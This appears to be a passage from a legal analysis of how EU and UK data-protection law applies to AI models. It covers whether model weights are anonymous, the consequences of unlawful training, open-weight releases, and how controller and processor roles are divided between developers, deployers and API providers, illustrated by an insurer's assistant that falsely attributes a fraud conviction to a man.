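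Under the EDPB's test, a model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are both insignificant for every person whose data the developer used in training:

1. the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods; and
2. the likelihood that someone could obtain it by querying the model, whether or not they meant to.

An authority must consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to recover personal details from a model. The likelihood of recovery must be "insignificant" but need not be zero. A model that protects almost everybody still fails if one person's details are easy to recover.

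The developer holds most of the evidence. An authority can examine how the developer chose its sources, how much personal data it removed, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the trained model. It can also examine the results of simulated attacks, such as membership inference, in which the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. The EDPB cautions that passing such a test is evidence only of resistance to that kind of attack. If the authority can't confirm from the documentation that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

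The available measurements make the Hamburg view hard to defend as a general rule. Nolte and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that large language models can memorise between 0.1 and 10 per cent of their training data word for word. For a model trained on a trillion words, that would be between one billion and 100 billion words. The range is wide and the estimate predates today's models. But the paper also reports that larger models memorise more than smaller ones, so there is no reason to expect growth alone to solve the problem. Models are also more likely to memorise text that appears often in the training data, and they reproduce more memorised text when the user gives them a longer passage to continue.

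These percentages cover all kinds of text, from software licences to song lyrics, so they don't measure how likely any one person's data is to be recovered. A politician whose biography appears on thousands of websites is much more exposed than someone mentioned once in a forum. The EDPB's test requires evidence about individuals, and a developer with an unusually careful training process might still pass it.

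### Data that is personal for one company and anonymous for another

The same information can be personal data for one company and anonymous for another. The leading case concerns the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks. While considering compensation for a bank's shareholders and creditors, the SRB collected their comments and passed some to an outside party in pseudonymised form, meaning the recipient would need additional information to connect a comment with its author. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters about the recipient.

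In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice confirmed that whether data is personal depends on the context. Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) explains that the comments related to their authors because they expressed the authors' personal opinions. However, the authors might be identifiable to one holder of the comments and not to another. The SRB still had to name the recipient, even if the comments were anonymous to that recipient. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data* quotes the Court's reason, which was that identifiability for this duty depended on the controller's own position when it collected the data.

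Applied to a model, this approach could divide the duties sensibly. A developer has the training data and specialists who know how to extract memorised text, while a small deployer may have neither. The same weights could then be personal data for the developer and anonymous for the deployer, so the duties attached to storing them would fall on the developer, which is better able to change the weights.

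But the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), another draft from July, would make it difficult for a deployer to rely on not knowing how to identify people. The means available to a company include those it could easily obtain from others, so a deployer that doesn't know how to attack a model might still count as able to identify people if it could hire someone who does. The EDPB also warns against relying on a company's lack of motivation to identify people, because motives change and people can be identified by accident.

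If the weights are personal data for the developer, they are also personal data for a cloud company that stores them on the developer's behalf, even if the cloud company could never extract anything from them. The processor doesn't get a separate assessment, because otherwise a controller could escape the law by outsourcing. The Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte (2026), Berlin's data protection authority, led the drafting, and the consultation ran until 30 October 2026.

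The draft includes a test for whether a conclusion about a person comes from that person's data. The test applies the same process, meant to make data anonymous, to the original dataset and to a copy without any data about a man named John Smith. If an observer can draw the same conclusion about Smith equally well from either result, the conclusion can't depend on his data and must come from general knowledge or patterns in the wider population.

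The EDPB wrote this test for anonymised data in general, but it fits the insurer's case well if *A* stands for training. If a model trained without any data about the accused man would still produce the claim that he has a conviction for fraud, the claim comes from general patterns, and in this respect the model's weights do not relate to him. If it would not, the claim depends on something in the training data about him. Training a second foundation model for every person who complains would be too expensive, so a developer could at best approximate the comparison, perhaps with much smaller models.

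The result would not settle his complaint in any case. The EDPB gives the example of inferring "Connor likes green" from "Green is a popular colour". The statement about colours is anonymous, but the inference is personal data about Connor. Similarly, a false answer that names the accused man is personal data about him even if the weights are anonymous. A finding that the weights are anonymous would remove the duties attached to storing the model, but the duty to deal with the answer would remain.

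The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal sought to change the definition of personal data. According to White, data would not necessarily have been personal merely because it could be used to identify someone. The EDPB and the EDPS, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, objected, and Wiewiórowski said the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". A compromise draft dated 20 February 2026 dropped the new definition, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. In October, the member states kept the new definition out and added standards for pseudonymisation.

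For developers, the more important change may be to the legal basis for training. White reports that the member states' position also clarifies the lawful ground for using personal data in AI training and allows some use of sensitive data, subject to safeguards. In September 2026 the campaign group noyb, an opponent of the change, argued in *AI* (2026) that a leaked earlier draft would presume that AI companies' interests override people's right to data protection. If a rule like this became law, authorities would find fewer models to have been trained unlawfully, but the rule would not make the models' answers more accurate.

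### When the training was unlawful

The EDPB uses three scenarios to assess whether using a model is unlawful if its developer had no valid legal basis for the personal data it used in training. The scenarios differ in whether the weights still contain personal data and whether the company using the model is the one that trained it.

In all of these cases, an authority can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the data it used unlawfully. If the developer can't erase only that data, the authority may order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model, provided this is proportionate. In deciding, the authority may take into account less drastic measures such as retraining, as well as the cost, the technical feasibility and the risk to the people concerned.

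In the first scenario, the weights contain personal data and the developer runs the model itself, so the company that trained the model unlawfully can also retrain it. If an authority orders the developer to delete the data, the developer can't keep using that data in the model. Without such an order, the unlawful training does not automatically make every later use unlawful. The authority has to consider whether training and use serve separate purposes, and how far the unlawful training affects the later use. The unlawful training matters particularly if the developer relies on *legitimate interests*, a legal basis that requires it to weigh its own interests against those of the people affected.

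The second scenario is the same except that a different company uses the model. That company must be able to show that its own processing is lawful, so it may have to look into what the developer did.

In the third scenario, the developer trains the model unlawfully but makes it anonymous before anyone uses it. If running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the unlawful training does not affect that operation. The GDPR does cover any personal data that users type into the model, but the developer's earlier breach does not make processing that data unlawful. The EDPB adds that asserting that a model is anonymous is not enough.

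This gives developers a good reason to remove personal data from their weights. It may also seem to let them turn unlawful training into a product that others can lawfully use, but the EDPB says authorities can still take measures over the training itself. National law may be stricter. The opinion mentions an Italian provision that bars the use of data processed in breach of data-protection rules.

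### What a deployer can find out about a model

In the second scenario, authorities should consider whether the deployer made an "appropriate assessment" of whether the developer had trained the model unlawfully. For example, the EDPB says a deployer should check where the data came from, whether it originated in a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The assessment should be more thorough if using the model creates greater risks for the people whose data is in it.

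The EDPB describes a deployer that has acquired the model and processes the personal data itself. This clearly fits a company that downloads weights and runs them on its own computers. It fits the insurer less well, because the model its assistant uses stays on the developer's servers, and the insurer's role there depends on who controls the processing behind the API. Even where the duty applies, it belongs to the controller. If the software company that built the assistant is only a processor, the insurer would have to make the assessment, although that company chose the model and probably knows more about it.

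Searching for published decisions against the developer might take only an afternoon. If a decision exists, the deployer can hardly claim to have been unaware of the problem. But finding none proves very little, since an authority may never have investigated the model.

The European Data Protection Board tells authorities to check whether a developer's records include the addresses of its sources, its risk assessments, the results of attack tests and the documentation it gave deployers about the remaining privacy risks. An authority can use its legal powers to demand all of this, whereas a deployer normally gets only what the developer has decided to share.

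Other evidence doesn't fully establish whether the developer used personal data lawfully. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to declare that they comply with EU data-protection law, but the EDPB says this may not be conclusive because it is a self-declaration. A deployer could also prompt the model to see whether it reveals personal data. If it did, that would suggest that the weights contain such data, but not that the developer lacked a legal basis for using it.

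Suppose the insurer learns that an authority has found the training unlawful. It can't give the developer a legal basis after the fact or remove anyone's records from the training data. It could demand a corrected version, move to another model or switch the assistant off. It could also argue that people face little risk because the developer has built in filters or access limits that the insurer can't bypass. The EDPB accepts that such measures are relevant where the deployer relies on legitimate interests. But if the finding is serious and no corrected version exists, the insurer's most effective response may be to stop using the model.

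More often the answer will be vague. The developer might reply that it relied on legitimate interests and considers its training lawful. A large customer could ask for more details and go elsewhere if it didn't get them, but a small one will probably file the reply and go ahead with deployment. It is unclear whether that would count as an appropriate assessment, since the EDPB lists factors to consider but sets no minimum. If such replies were generally accepted as enough, thousands of deployers could complete the assessment without learning anything about the training data.

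The duty is more useful once a regulator has acted. A finding against a developer affects every deployer in Europe that uses the model, and their customers may start asking questions too. The developer could lose far more in sales than it pays in fines, which gives it a stronger reason to retrain. The EDPB also notes that the developer may have to tell deployers about corrections and erasures, which would help if deployers had already launched their products before the finding.

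Even a thorough assessment would do little to help the man accused of fraud, because it concerns whether the developer was allowed to use people's data. A model trained lawfully can still generate a false statement that someone was convicted.

### After a developer releases the weights

Releasing the weights gives other companies much more power over a model. The ICO prefers the term "open-access" to "open-source", because developers release different combinations of weights, code and training data under different conditions. With the most open releases, a company can download everything it needs to change a model fundamentally. If it changes the model on its own computers and for its own purposes, independently of any agreement with the developer, the ICO suggests that the company may be a distinct controller. The developer is still the controller for the original training.

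The developer may also be a controller for the release. If the weights contain personal data, publishing them discloses that data, and the disclosure must be fair, lawful and transparent. In one of the ICO's examples, a developer sells an off-the-shelf copy of its model to a company that combines it with other systems to build a public application. The buyer is the controller for building the application. The developer "could be a controller" for selling the copy, depending on whether anyone could identify people from the model. A developer that supplied a model containing no personal data might have no role in the buyer's processing.

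A released model is harder to treat as anonymous than a private one. The EDPB contrasts a model that only a company's employees can use with one available to an unknown number of people, who may try an unknown range of attacks. It also notes that some safeguards make it harder to obtain personal data through queries but don't stop someone with direct access to the model from extracting it. A filter that works well on the developer's servers therefore gives much less protection once anyone can download the weights and run them without it.

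A licence that forbids users to extract personal data is not enough on its own to make a model anonymous. The Court of Justice has accepted that a method of identifying people may be disregarded if the law prohibits it and the likelihood of its use is insignificant. But under the EDPB's draft on anonymisation, a contractual ban does not count as a prohibition by law and can only support technical measures. The draft also says that authorities should consider how reliable and enforceable the contract terms are. A developer that doesn't know who has its model will have trouble enforcing the licence.

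The status of the weights can also change after their release. A developer might publish a model in January after it has passed every known extraction test, and researchers might find a new attack in June that recovers people's telephone numbers. Under the EDPB's draft, data that was once anonymous becomes personal again when the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, and the controller is accountable for processing it. The developer can stop offering the file and publish a corrected version. Companies that downloaded the old one may find that they have been storing personal data, and each has to decide what to do. Article 19 may not help much, because telling every recipient about an erasure could be impossible if the developer has no list of them.

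The ICO calls releasing such material irreversible. It also warns that people may lose control over how others use their data, and that users may remove the developer's security measures. It therefore wants developers to think in advance about their own loss of control. A developer that plans to release a model should consider how this loss affects the balance of interests that justifies its training, and the requirement to collect data only for specified purposes. It should do so before the release, while it can still remove data, retrain the model or keep it private.

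Suppose the insurer's assistant runs on open weights, which the software company has downloaded to its own servers. This helps the accused man in one respect, because the software company can fine-tune its copy, add a filter or replace the model without asking the developer. The companies he is dealing with can therefore act on his complaint, though they may not succeed. Nolte and colleagues show an edit to a small language model that changed its answer to the targeted question but not to a related one. Still, the insurer can no longer say that the problem lies entirely in somebody else's system.

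His position is worse in another respect, because correcting the insurer's copy does not correct anyone else's. If fifty other companies use the same weights, he would have to find and persuade each of them. The developer can publish an improved version but can't make anyone install it. Some copies will belong to private individuals, and the GDPR does not apply to people who process data for purely personal or household purposes. A website that hosts the model can remove its file, which stops new downloads from that site but does not affect existing copies. The ICO had not settled what role such intermediaries have and asked them for evidence.

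The ICO suggests *structured access* as an alternative when a developer can't erase or effectively anonymise the personal data in a model. The developer would release the model under technical and organisational controls, for instance through an API or for use on a customer's hardware. With an API, the developer can update the model for everyone at once or withdraw it completely. It can update or disable a copy on a customer's hardware only if it has kept the technical means to do so.

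Structured access makes deployers more dependent on the developer. A company using a model through an API may have to wait for a correction that the developer has little commercial reason to make, whereas a company with its own copy of the open weights can correct an error even if the developer ignores the complaint or has gone out of business. The ICO's suggestion protects people better when the developer can be made to respond, which depends partly on whether the law treats the developer as a controller or a processor when it runs the model for others.

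## Running a closed model through an API

When a company uses a closed model through an API, the provider processes any personal data in the request or the answer, so under the GDPR it must be either a controller or a processor. Kathryn Wynn, a data-protection lawyer at Pinsent Masons, says developers may sell this access on non-negotiable terms that assume the customer is the controller and the developer is a processor. If that assumption is right, the customer is responsible for the accuracy of a model it can't change.

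In August 2024, the ICO said in its fifth call for evidence on generative AI that many companies had described their relationship as one of controller and processor when joint control might be more accurate.

### The ICO's argument for joint control

Before it has any customers, the developer chooses the training data, the architecture, the training settings and the measures against known risks. It also decides how much of the finished model outsiders can see. Customers are unlikely to have a say in any of this.

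The ICO says these decisions can "to some degree, pre-determine the means of processing during the deployment". For instance, when someone asks a model about a named person, the answer depends partly on which texts about that person the developer collected and on whether a filter blocks the reply.

The customer makes some decisions of its own. The ICO gives the example of a law firm using a language model to summarise legal documents. The firm decides the purpose and the context, which is internal work on papers that may name clients and other people. The firm's influence over the nature and scope of the processing is less clear, particularly with a closed model, because it may lack the information it needs. The ICO thinks a deployer is unlikely to have enough control if it can't understand or change the decisions behind the processing. It also worries that a company with sole responsibility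 on paper may fail to notice or manage the risks.

The ICO concludes that developers and deployers of closed models often share objectives and both influence the processing, which makes joint control likelier than a controller and processor pair. It does not apply this to every case. When a company deploys a model that another company developed, the ICO sees three possible outcomes:

- The two companies are joint controllers if both take part in deciding how and why each processing operation works.
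- The developer is a processor if it follows the instructions of a customer that can influence both the purposes and the means. In practice, the developer may have to give the customer enough information to check that the processing is lawful.
- The developer has no role if it has merely made a product that others decide to use. It may, for example, have trained the model without personal data.

A developer that runs the model itself will find it hard to claim that it is neither a controller nor a processor, because its servers receive whatever personal data customers send. That claim fits a developer that sells copies of its model, or whose model runs on a cloud company's servers without giving it access to the requests.

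The seventh row of the ICO's first scenario covers API use. Company A has fine-tuned its base model on data from company B's customers and runs the fine-tuned model on its own cloud to produce answers for B. The ICO classifies B as the controller and A as its processor if B has "meaningful influence and control over the overarching decisions" while the model is in use. It classifies them as joint controllers if they determine the purposes and means together and their decisions are inextricably linked in the outcome, even if one has more influence.

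B is an unusually influential customer, since its own data helped to shape the model. The insurer in the running example sends requests to the same model as everyone else, so on the ICO's reasoning the model's developer would find it harder than A to qualify as a processor. But the insurer can have the system instructions rewritten and choose which documents its assistant searches, and these also affect the answers. The ICO does not say how much influence is "meaningful", although the choice between its two classifications depends on it.

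### The consultation and the industry's objections

The ICO published its response in December 2024. It had received 16 replies, seven through its survey and nine by email. Five came from the technology sector, four from industry groups and two from law firms. Five of the seven survey respondents agreed with the ICO's analysis, but this is a very small sample and excludes the email replies. Technology companies and trade bodies mostly thought that developers have too little control at the deployment stage to be controllers or joint controllers, and are processors instead.

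Developers accepted that they are controllers for developing their models. Some agreed that they might also be joint controllers for deployment in certain cases, but argued that deployers usually have entirely separate purposes. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a think tank, makes this argument most fully in its submission, *Allocating Controllership across the Generative AI Supply Chain* (2024). It points out that deployers choose what to use a model for, judge whether it suits the task, and decide whether to put personal data into it. Developers often can't see those purposes. CIPL therefore expects separate controllers in sequence, with the developer responsible for training and the deployer for use.

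CIPL illustrates this with a developer that licenses a trained model to another company, which then fine-tunes it or builds it into products. The example is persuasive when the second company controls its own copy. With an API, however, the developer still runs the model and handles the data in every request, so it still needs a role at that stage. CIPL says it could be a processor for the customer's inputs and outputs, as with algorithms in other software sold as a service. In that case, the companies are "separate controllers" in that the developer is the controller for training and the deployer for deployment, and the deployer alone is the controller for each answer.

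Another objection was that joint control would make the law less certain. One technology company told the ICO that joint control created confusion, and preferred contracts that defined roles and liabilities. The ICO replied that contracts can't override the facts. It also thought that some respondents had misunderstood joint control, which doesn't have to mean equal responsibility. That point addresses the fear of unlimited responsibility better than the complaint about uncertainty, because companies would still have to work out whether they were joint controllers. Many respondents asked for more worked examples, and the ICO invited them to discuss the issue further.

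A trade body warned that in a joint arrangement, the company with more bargaining power might push its obligations onto the other, and that coordinating the two might delay replies to people who ask for their data. The law firm Cripps had a similar concern about joint liability between unequal companies, and suggested that treating them as independent controllers might be better where one makes far more of the decisions. It also questioned whether the existing categories suit generative AI at all.

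The ICO did not reply separately on bargaining power, but the objection seems weaker than it first appears, because a powerful developer can also impose terms that make its customer the sole controller, which is the practice Wynn describes. Joint control at least lets people approach either company. Delay is a risk with processors too. The insurer may have to ask the software company for help, and the software company may have to ask the developer, while the insurer's deadline runs.

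The ICO kept its position that, given many current practices, developers of closed models are unlikely to be able to claim to be processors at the deployment stage. But it said the answer depends in each case on what information the deployer has and how much control the developer gives it. A developer that offers its customers more settings and better documentation therefore has a better argument for being a processor.

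### Design choices and the means of processing

All software limits what its users can do with data. An accounting program fixes how it sorts entries and calculates totals, and most customers can't rewrite it, but its maker doesn't become a controller of every customer's accounts. A model developer could argue that its design choices are of the same kind, only more complicated. The EDPB gives this argument some support by including software among the non-essential means.

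Under the GDPR's definition, a controller must also help determine the *purposes* of the processing. The ICO refers to shared objectives but doesn't identify one in row 7. The insurer wants to answer questions about claims, and the developer wants to sell access to its model. If payment were the developer's only interest, it would still be a processor under the EDPB's guidelines. In *Fashion ID*, by contrast, Facebook wanted the visitors' data for itself. A developer that kept the insurer's conversations to improve its own products would be more like Facebook than one that answered each request and then deleted it.

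The comparison with ordinary software is weak in one respect, though, because a model can add personal data that the customer never supplied, while an accounting program works on the entries the customer puts into it. Under the EDPB's test, the choice of which data to use, and about whom, belongs to a controller, and the developer made that choice for information that comes from training.

Two requests to the same API can therefore deserve different treatment. When the law firm asks for a summary of a contract, the firm supplies the personal data and the model's design affects the quality of the summary. The insurer's customer supplies only the other driver's name and an account of the collision, and the model adds the conviction for fraud. When it adds the conviction, the developer's service is closer to a search engine or a credit agency than to an accounting program. Google and SCHUFA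 both gathered information about people and supplied it to others, who used it for their own purposes.

The ICO's approach is compatible with this distinction, though the ICO doesn't draw it. The ICO warns companies not to group together processing activities that have different objectives or risks, and accepts that a developer may be a joint controller for some aspects of deployment and a processor for others. It also notes that models can encode an association between a person and an attribute, then output it when it isn't true. One of its examples is an Oxford academic whom a model described as teaching at Cambridge.

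A developer would reply that it never chose to say the man had a conviction. The claim may not appear in any document it collected. That is a reasonable objection to treating the false statement as a decision about data, but the developer did decide to sell a model that answers questions about named people, and it could have restricted such answers. It is uncertain whether this gives the developer a purpose of its own. A court could find that it does if general knowledge about the world, including the people in it, is part of what makes the model worth buying. A court could also find that the developer simply provides a tool, and that the insurer made a mistake in using it for questions about other drivers.

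In the ICO's second scenario, a consultancy analyses the sentiment of queries for a client. The two could be joint controllers if the client gives only high-level instructions and the consultancy uses a lot of its own judgement. Instructions to a model are often high-level too. An insurer may tell its assistant little more than to help customers with their claims. But the consultancy's staff exercise judgement about that client's data, whereas the developer made its design choices earlier and for all its customers. The comparison supports joint control only if those general choices count as judgement about the insurer's data, which developers dispute.

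### Information and control

The ICO argues for joint control on the grounds that deployers can't change a closed model and often don't know how it works. Their lack of knowledge is a much weaker reason than their inability to change the model. CIPL argues that the information a deployer receives is a matter of transparency and compliance, and shouldn't determine anyone's role.

CIPL is probably right about this. If the developer gave the insurer a complete list of its training sources and every test result, the insurer could choose better between models, but it still couldn't change this one. If sharing that information made the developer a processor, the developer would have fewer duties but just as much power over the model, and the accused man would have one fewer company to ask for a correction.

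It would also be odd if the developer's role depended on its customer's expertise. A small bakery and a bank with a large machine-learning department might use the same model under the same contract. The bank could probably understand far more of the documentation, but neither could change the weights. The CIPL submission adds that a deployer can't shift its obligations to the developer by neglecting its own checks, and that even a less sophisticated company can use tools to test how a model performs for the company's purpose.

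Such tests are useful for measuring how often an assistant misstates the terms of an insurance policy, but much less useful for finding false claims about particular people. The insurer can't ask about every driver its customers might collide with, and a question the assistant answered correctly in testing may get a wrong answer when a customer phrases it differently. Testing therefore doesn't fully replace control over the model, even for a careful deployer.

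Deployers need information about a model whether they are controllers or processors. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum says in *Harnessing Innovation and Growth Opportunities from AI Foundation Models* that deployers of both open and closed models need to know how the developer built the model so that they can make informed decisions about personal data and check their own compliance. For example, a deployer that learns of a model's weaknesses might decide not to let the model discuss named people.

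### The starting point in the EU

EU authorities don't have to follow the ICO. Their common starting point is the EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors. France's CNIL, Germany's authorities, Spain's AEPD and the European Data Protection Supervisor are represented on the EDPB.

The ICO treats customers' lack of influence over a service as a sign that the provider may share control. In the board's cloud storage example, however, the provider remains a processor even though its customers can change almost nothing. Sweden's IMY also considers the customer normally to be the controller for its own use of a model.

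The cloud example strongly supports treating the developer as a processor for the text that the insurer sends. It gives weaker support for the answer about the other driver, because a storage service doesn't invent new facts about the people in its customers' files. An EU authority could still reach the ICO's result if it treated the two companies' decisions as converging and also found that the developer had a purpose of its own.

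A company that sells the same API in London and Paris could face different expectations about its role. In *Mind the gap*, Jameson compares the EDPB's approach with the expectations for developers that the UK regulator published in October 2026, and finds the two broadly aligned, with differences in practical detail and documentation. The UK expectations cover transparency, lawful basis, people's rights, personal data in models and sensitive data, but not who is the controller when a customer uses a model.

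### The insurer, the software company and the developer

The insurer is a controller whichever view of the developer's role prevails. It chose to put an assistant on its website and decided what the assistant was for and which documents it would search. It can't avoid responsibility by saying that the model wrote the answer.

The software company is a processor if it runs the assistant for the insurer, on the insurer's instructions. Choosing the model or programming language wouldn't necessarily change that. But if the insurer asked only for "something to help with claims", and the software company decided which customer records the assistant could read and how long to keep the conversations, the company would risk becoming a controller too, because those decisions concern the essential means of processing.

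The developer's role is the hardest to determine. In the table, the developer's design of the model can count as part of the service it provides, a decision about the means of all the insurer's processing, or a decision only about the information the model adds.

| View of the developer's design choices | Developer's role | Who owes the man an accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Product design | Processor, or sub-processor if it works for the software company | The insurer |
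| A decision about the means of the insurer's processing | Joint controller with the insurer | The insurer and the developer |
| A decision only about what the model adds from training | Processor for the question and the insurer's documents; joint controller for the claim about the conviction | The insurer and the developer |

If the model is only a product, the man has to pursue the insurer. The insurer can have the software company block his name or switch the assistant off. It can also ask the developer for help, but that request would usually go through the software company and depend on the contracts between them. The developer might reply that its service cannot correct a statement about one person, and the insurer would then have to rely on its own measures.

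Those measures could be effective on the insurer's website, because an assistant that can't mention the man can't accuse him of fraud. But a rival insurer may use the same model, and its assistant could make the same accusation. The man would have to discover this and complain again. He could also approach the developer as the controller for training, but if the claim appears nowhere in the training data, there may be no record for the developer to correct or erase.

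Joint control would give him a direct claim against the developer for the answer itself. The developer would have to take reasonable steps to stop the false statement, and its contract with the insurer couldn't stop him from asking it to. Wynn of Pinsent Masons says joint controllers should allocate each responsibility to the company best placed to manage it. Here the insurer could check its documents and reply to him, while the developer dealt with the model.

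Even then, the developer's duty might be narrower than he would like. The developer would be a joint controller for answers produced for the insurer, so it could perhaps comply by adding a filter to that account. Filtering the claim for every customer or correcting the model would protect him more widely. Developers might do this because it is cheaper than handling the same complaint from fifty deployers, but joint control with one insurer doesn't clearly require it.

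Under the view that separates what the model adds, he would have the same claim against the developer, but the developer would be responsible for less. If the false conviction had come from a document in the insurer's own files, the insurer alone would have to correct it. This view best matches duties to the ability to fix the error, and it doesn't make the developer answer for every document a customer uploads. But someone would have to establish where the error came from. The man sees only the answer, or hears about it from someone else, so he would need to be able to approach both companies before anyone had settled that.

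In the UK, joint control is a serious possibility under the ICO's position, but that position comes from a consultation and each case depends on its facts. In the EU, the developer has a good argument that it is a processor for the customer's question and the insurer's documents, but a weaker one for an accusation that neither the customer nor the insurer supplied.

### Agents and the ICO's forthcoming code

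AI agents are systems that can plan and carry out tasks, often by using other software. A January 2026 ICO report on agents listed the allocation of controller and processor roles through the supply chain as one of the new data-protection risks. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* notes that the report set out early thinking and was not formal guidance.

Some of the control a deployer has over an agent is easy to identify. According to the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a deployer can often set which actions an agent may take and which information it may use. For example, it might let the agent make purchases up to a certain amount and require permission above that. These settings strengthen the case for treating the deployer as a controller for what the agent does. Because they can determine which personal data the agent uses, they are also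 closer to what the EDPB calls essential means than a request for a helpful answer is.

However, the ICO warns that agents may misinterpret instructions or behave unexpectedly. As agents become more autonomous, neither developers nor deployers will fully control their behaviour, but both can decide whether to deploy them and how much risk to accept. The ICO puts some responsibility on suppliers, who should have good governance in place before they sell a system and make sure it suits the customer's task, particularly since members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to fix problems themselves.

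Suppose the insurer replaces its assistant with an agent that opens claim files and passes information to other companies' systems. The agent records the false conviction in its memory and later uses it to decide which claims to investigate. The ICO notes that an error in an agent's memory can affect many decisions, and that false information can spread through databases and other agents. The remedy might be a simple reset or a more fundamental change to the model. The software company could probably delete the entry in a few minutes. But if the model had made up the conviction, the agent might record it again the next time someone mentioned the man's name, and the developer would have to fix that in the model itself.

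The ICO asked for more evidence on 8 October 2026, in a call that closed on 20 November. *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026) lists 30 requests, five of which concern accountability. In one, the ICO asks what developers should tell deployers so that they can set out their roles as controllers and processors. Deployers of closed models already had the same practical problem in 2024, but more companies are involved if the agent uses outside tools.

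On the day the call opened, the ICO also announced that ten large developers had changed, or promised to change, how they handle personal data. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that the changes include clearer information, stronger ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher checks on safeguards. Stronger ways to exercise rights could help someone like the accused man even if nobody resolves the developer's role, provided they cover answers given through other companies' products and not only the developer's own chatbot.

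*AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO's latest work on advertising, puts more emphasis on what customers should demand. Published on 13 November, it finds that companies have become more dependent on suppliers for information about how systems process data. They need evidence about data sources, purposes, responsibilities and controls, and shouldn't rely only on labels or contractual assurances. A large advertiser may be able to insist on this evidence, but a small one using a closed model may get the same standard document as everyone else. The law firm Wiggin says the ICO plans to publish resources to help organisations carry out checks when buying off-the-shelf cloud AI tools, which might make it easier for small customers to ask the right questions.

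The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. This duty comes from regulations due to take effect on 12 May 2026, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026). In May, the ICO (2026) included the code and dedicated guidance on agents in its plans for the following year. Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) reports that the ICO was still preparing the code in August.

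The code could resolve the uncertainty in row 7 by explaining what counts as meaningful influence. The insurer can rewrite its instructions, restrict the documents its assistant searches and move to another model, but it can't change how the current model responds to a man's name. If those three powers are enough for meaningful influence, the developer can be a processor for the whole exchange. If the insurer also needs some influence over what the model adds about people, few customers of closed models could be sole controllers for answers containing such additions.

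## What the contracts say, and chains of sub-processors

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google all call themselves processors for the content business customers send to their models. An authority can disregard that label if the facts contradict it. Until one does, the contracts largely determine whom a customer can complain to, how long a provider keeps a conversation, and which company bears the cost of a wrong answer.

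### The standard business terms

OpenAI's data processing addendum (2025), which has applied since 1 January 2026, makes OpenAI a processor acting for the customer. Under Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), the customer is the controller and Anthropic is the processor. Microsoft and Google take much the same position for their main business services, but all four companies are controllers for some other data.

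| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft | Google (paid Gemini API, 2025 terms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role for business content | Processor | Processor | Processor for its main online services | Processor |
| Examples of data it handles as a controller | Personal ChatGPT accounts | Personal Claude accounts | Much of the personal data from Windows | Account, billing and usage data |
| Retention and abuse monitoring | Customer is responsible for certain settings, such as retention periods | API content for 30 days; flagged content for up to two years | 90 days after a subscription ends | 55 days, to detect abuse |
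| Answers | Customer must check them | Customer must check them; Anthropic covers intellectual-property claims only | Copyright commitment for some products | Customer should use discretion before relying on them |

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require the customer to judge whether an answer suits its purpose and to warn its users that factual statements may be wrong. Anthropic gives no warranty of accuracy. It will defend a customer against a claim that an answer infringes someone's copyright, but makes no similar promise about false statements about people. Apart from such defence obligations, the terms cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

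If the software company behind the insurer's assistant had bought its model on these terms and paid €5,000 over the year, it could recover at most €5,000 from the developer, to the extent that the law allows the cap. The cap doesn't limit the claim of the man accused of fraud, because he never agreed to it. But it could leave the insurer or the software company paying for an error that only the developer can correct.

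Anthropic's addendum may not cover the sentence that harmed him. It makes Anthropic a processor for "Customer Personal Data", which means personal data *submitted* through the service by or for the customer, and nobody submitted the conviction. The commercial terms use a broader term, "Customer Content", which includes answers, but the addendum doesn't use it to assign the roles. In its documentation for Claude models on its Foundry platform, Microsoft treats Anthropic as the processor for both prompts and outputs. OpenAI defines customer data as the personal data it processes on the customer's behalf. That could include answers, but the definition is circular, because the dispute is about whether OpenAI produces them on the customer's behalf.

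OpenAI's customers also promise that they have given every notice and obtained every consent the law requires. The insurer can inform its own customers, but it has no way to inform another driver before somebody types in his name.

### Instructions that the provider writes

Under OpenAI's addendum, the documented instructions that bind it as a processor are the contract itself and whatever the customer enters through the service's settings and tools. Because OpenAI drafted the contract, it wrote many of the instructions it promises to follow. This arrangement is practical for a company with many customers, and the EDPB accepts that a customer can remain the controller even under terms it cannot negotiate.

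Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms* are a more extreme example. Under these terms, a customer that uses Dragon Copilot, an assistant for clinicians, "instructs" Microsoft to train AI models on the customer's data, and a customer that disagrees should stop using the product.

The terms can also change in the middle of a task. If an assistant built on Foundry searches the web through Microsoft's Bing tool, Microsoft's general privacy statement applies to the search instead of its data protection addendum. Microsoft also uses that statement for data it handles as a controller. An insurer whose assistant looked up the other driver this way could be sending his name to Microsoft first as a processor and then as a controller.

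### Personal accounts

The position is much simpler when someone uses a chatbot through a personal account, because the developer offers the service directly to the public and accepts that it is a controller. ConductAtlas, which compares versions of company policies, reproduces the Anthropic privacy policy that took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy allows Anthropic to train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out. Where the GDPR applies, Anthropic promises to answer people's requests within a month, or up to three months in complex cases, but warns that requests about its training data are complicated.

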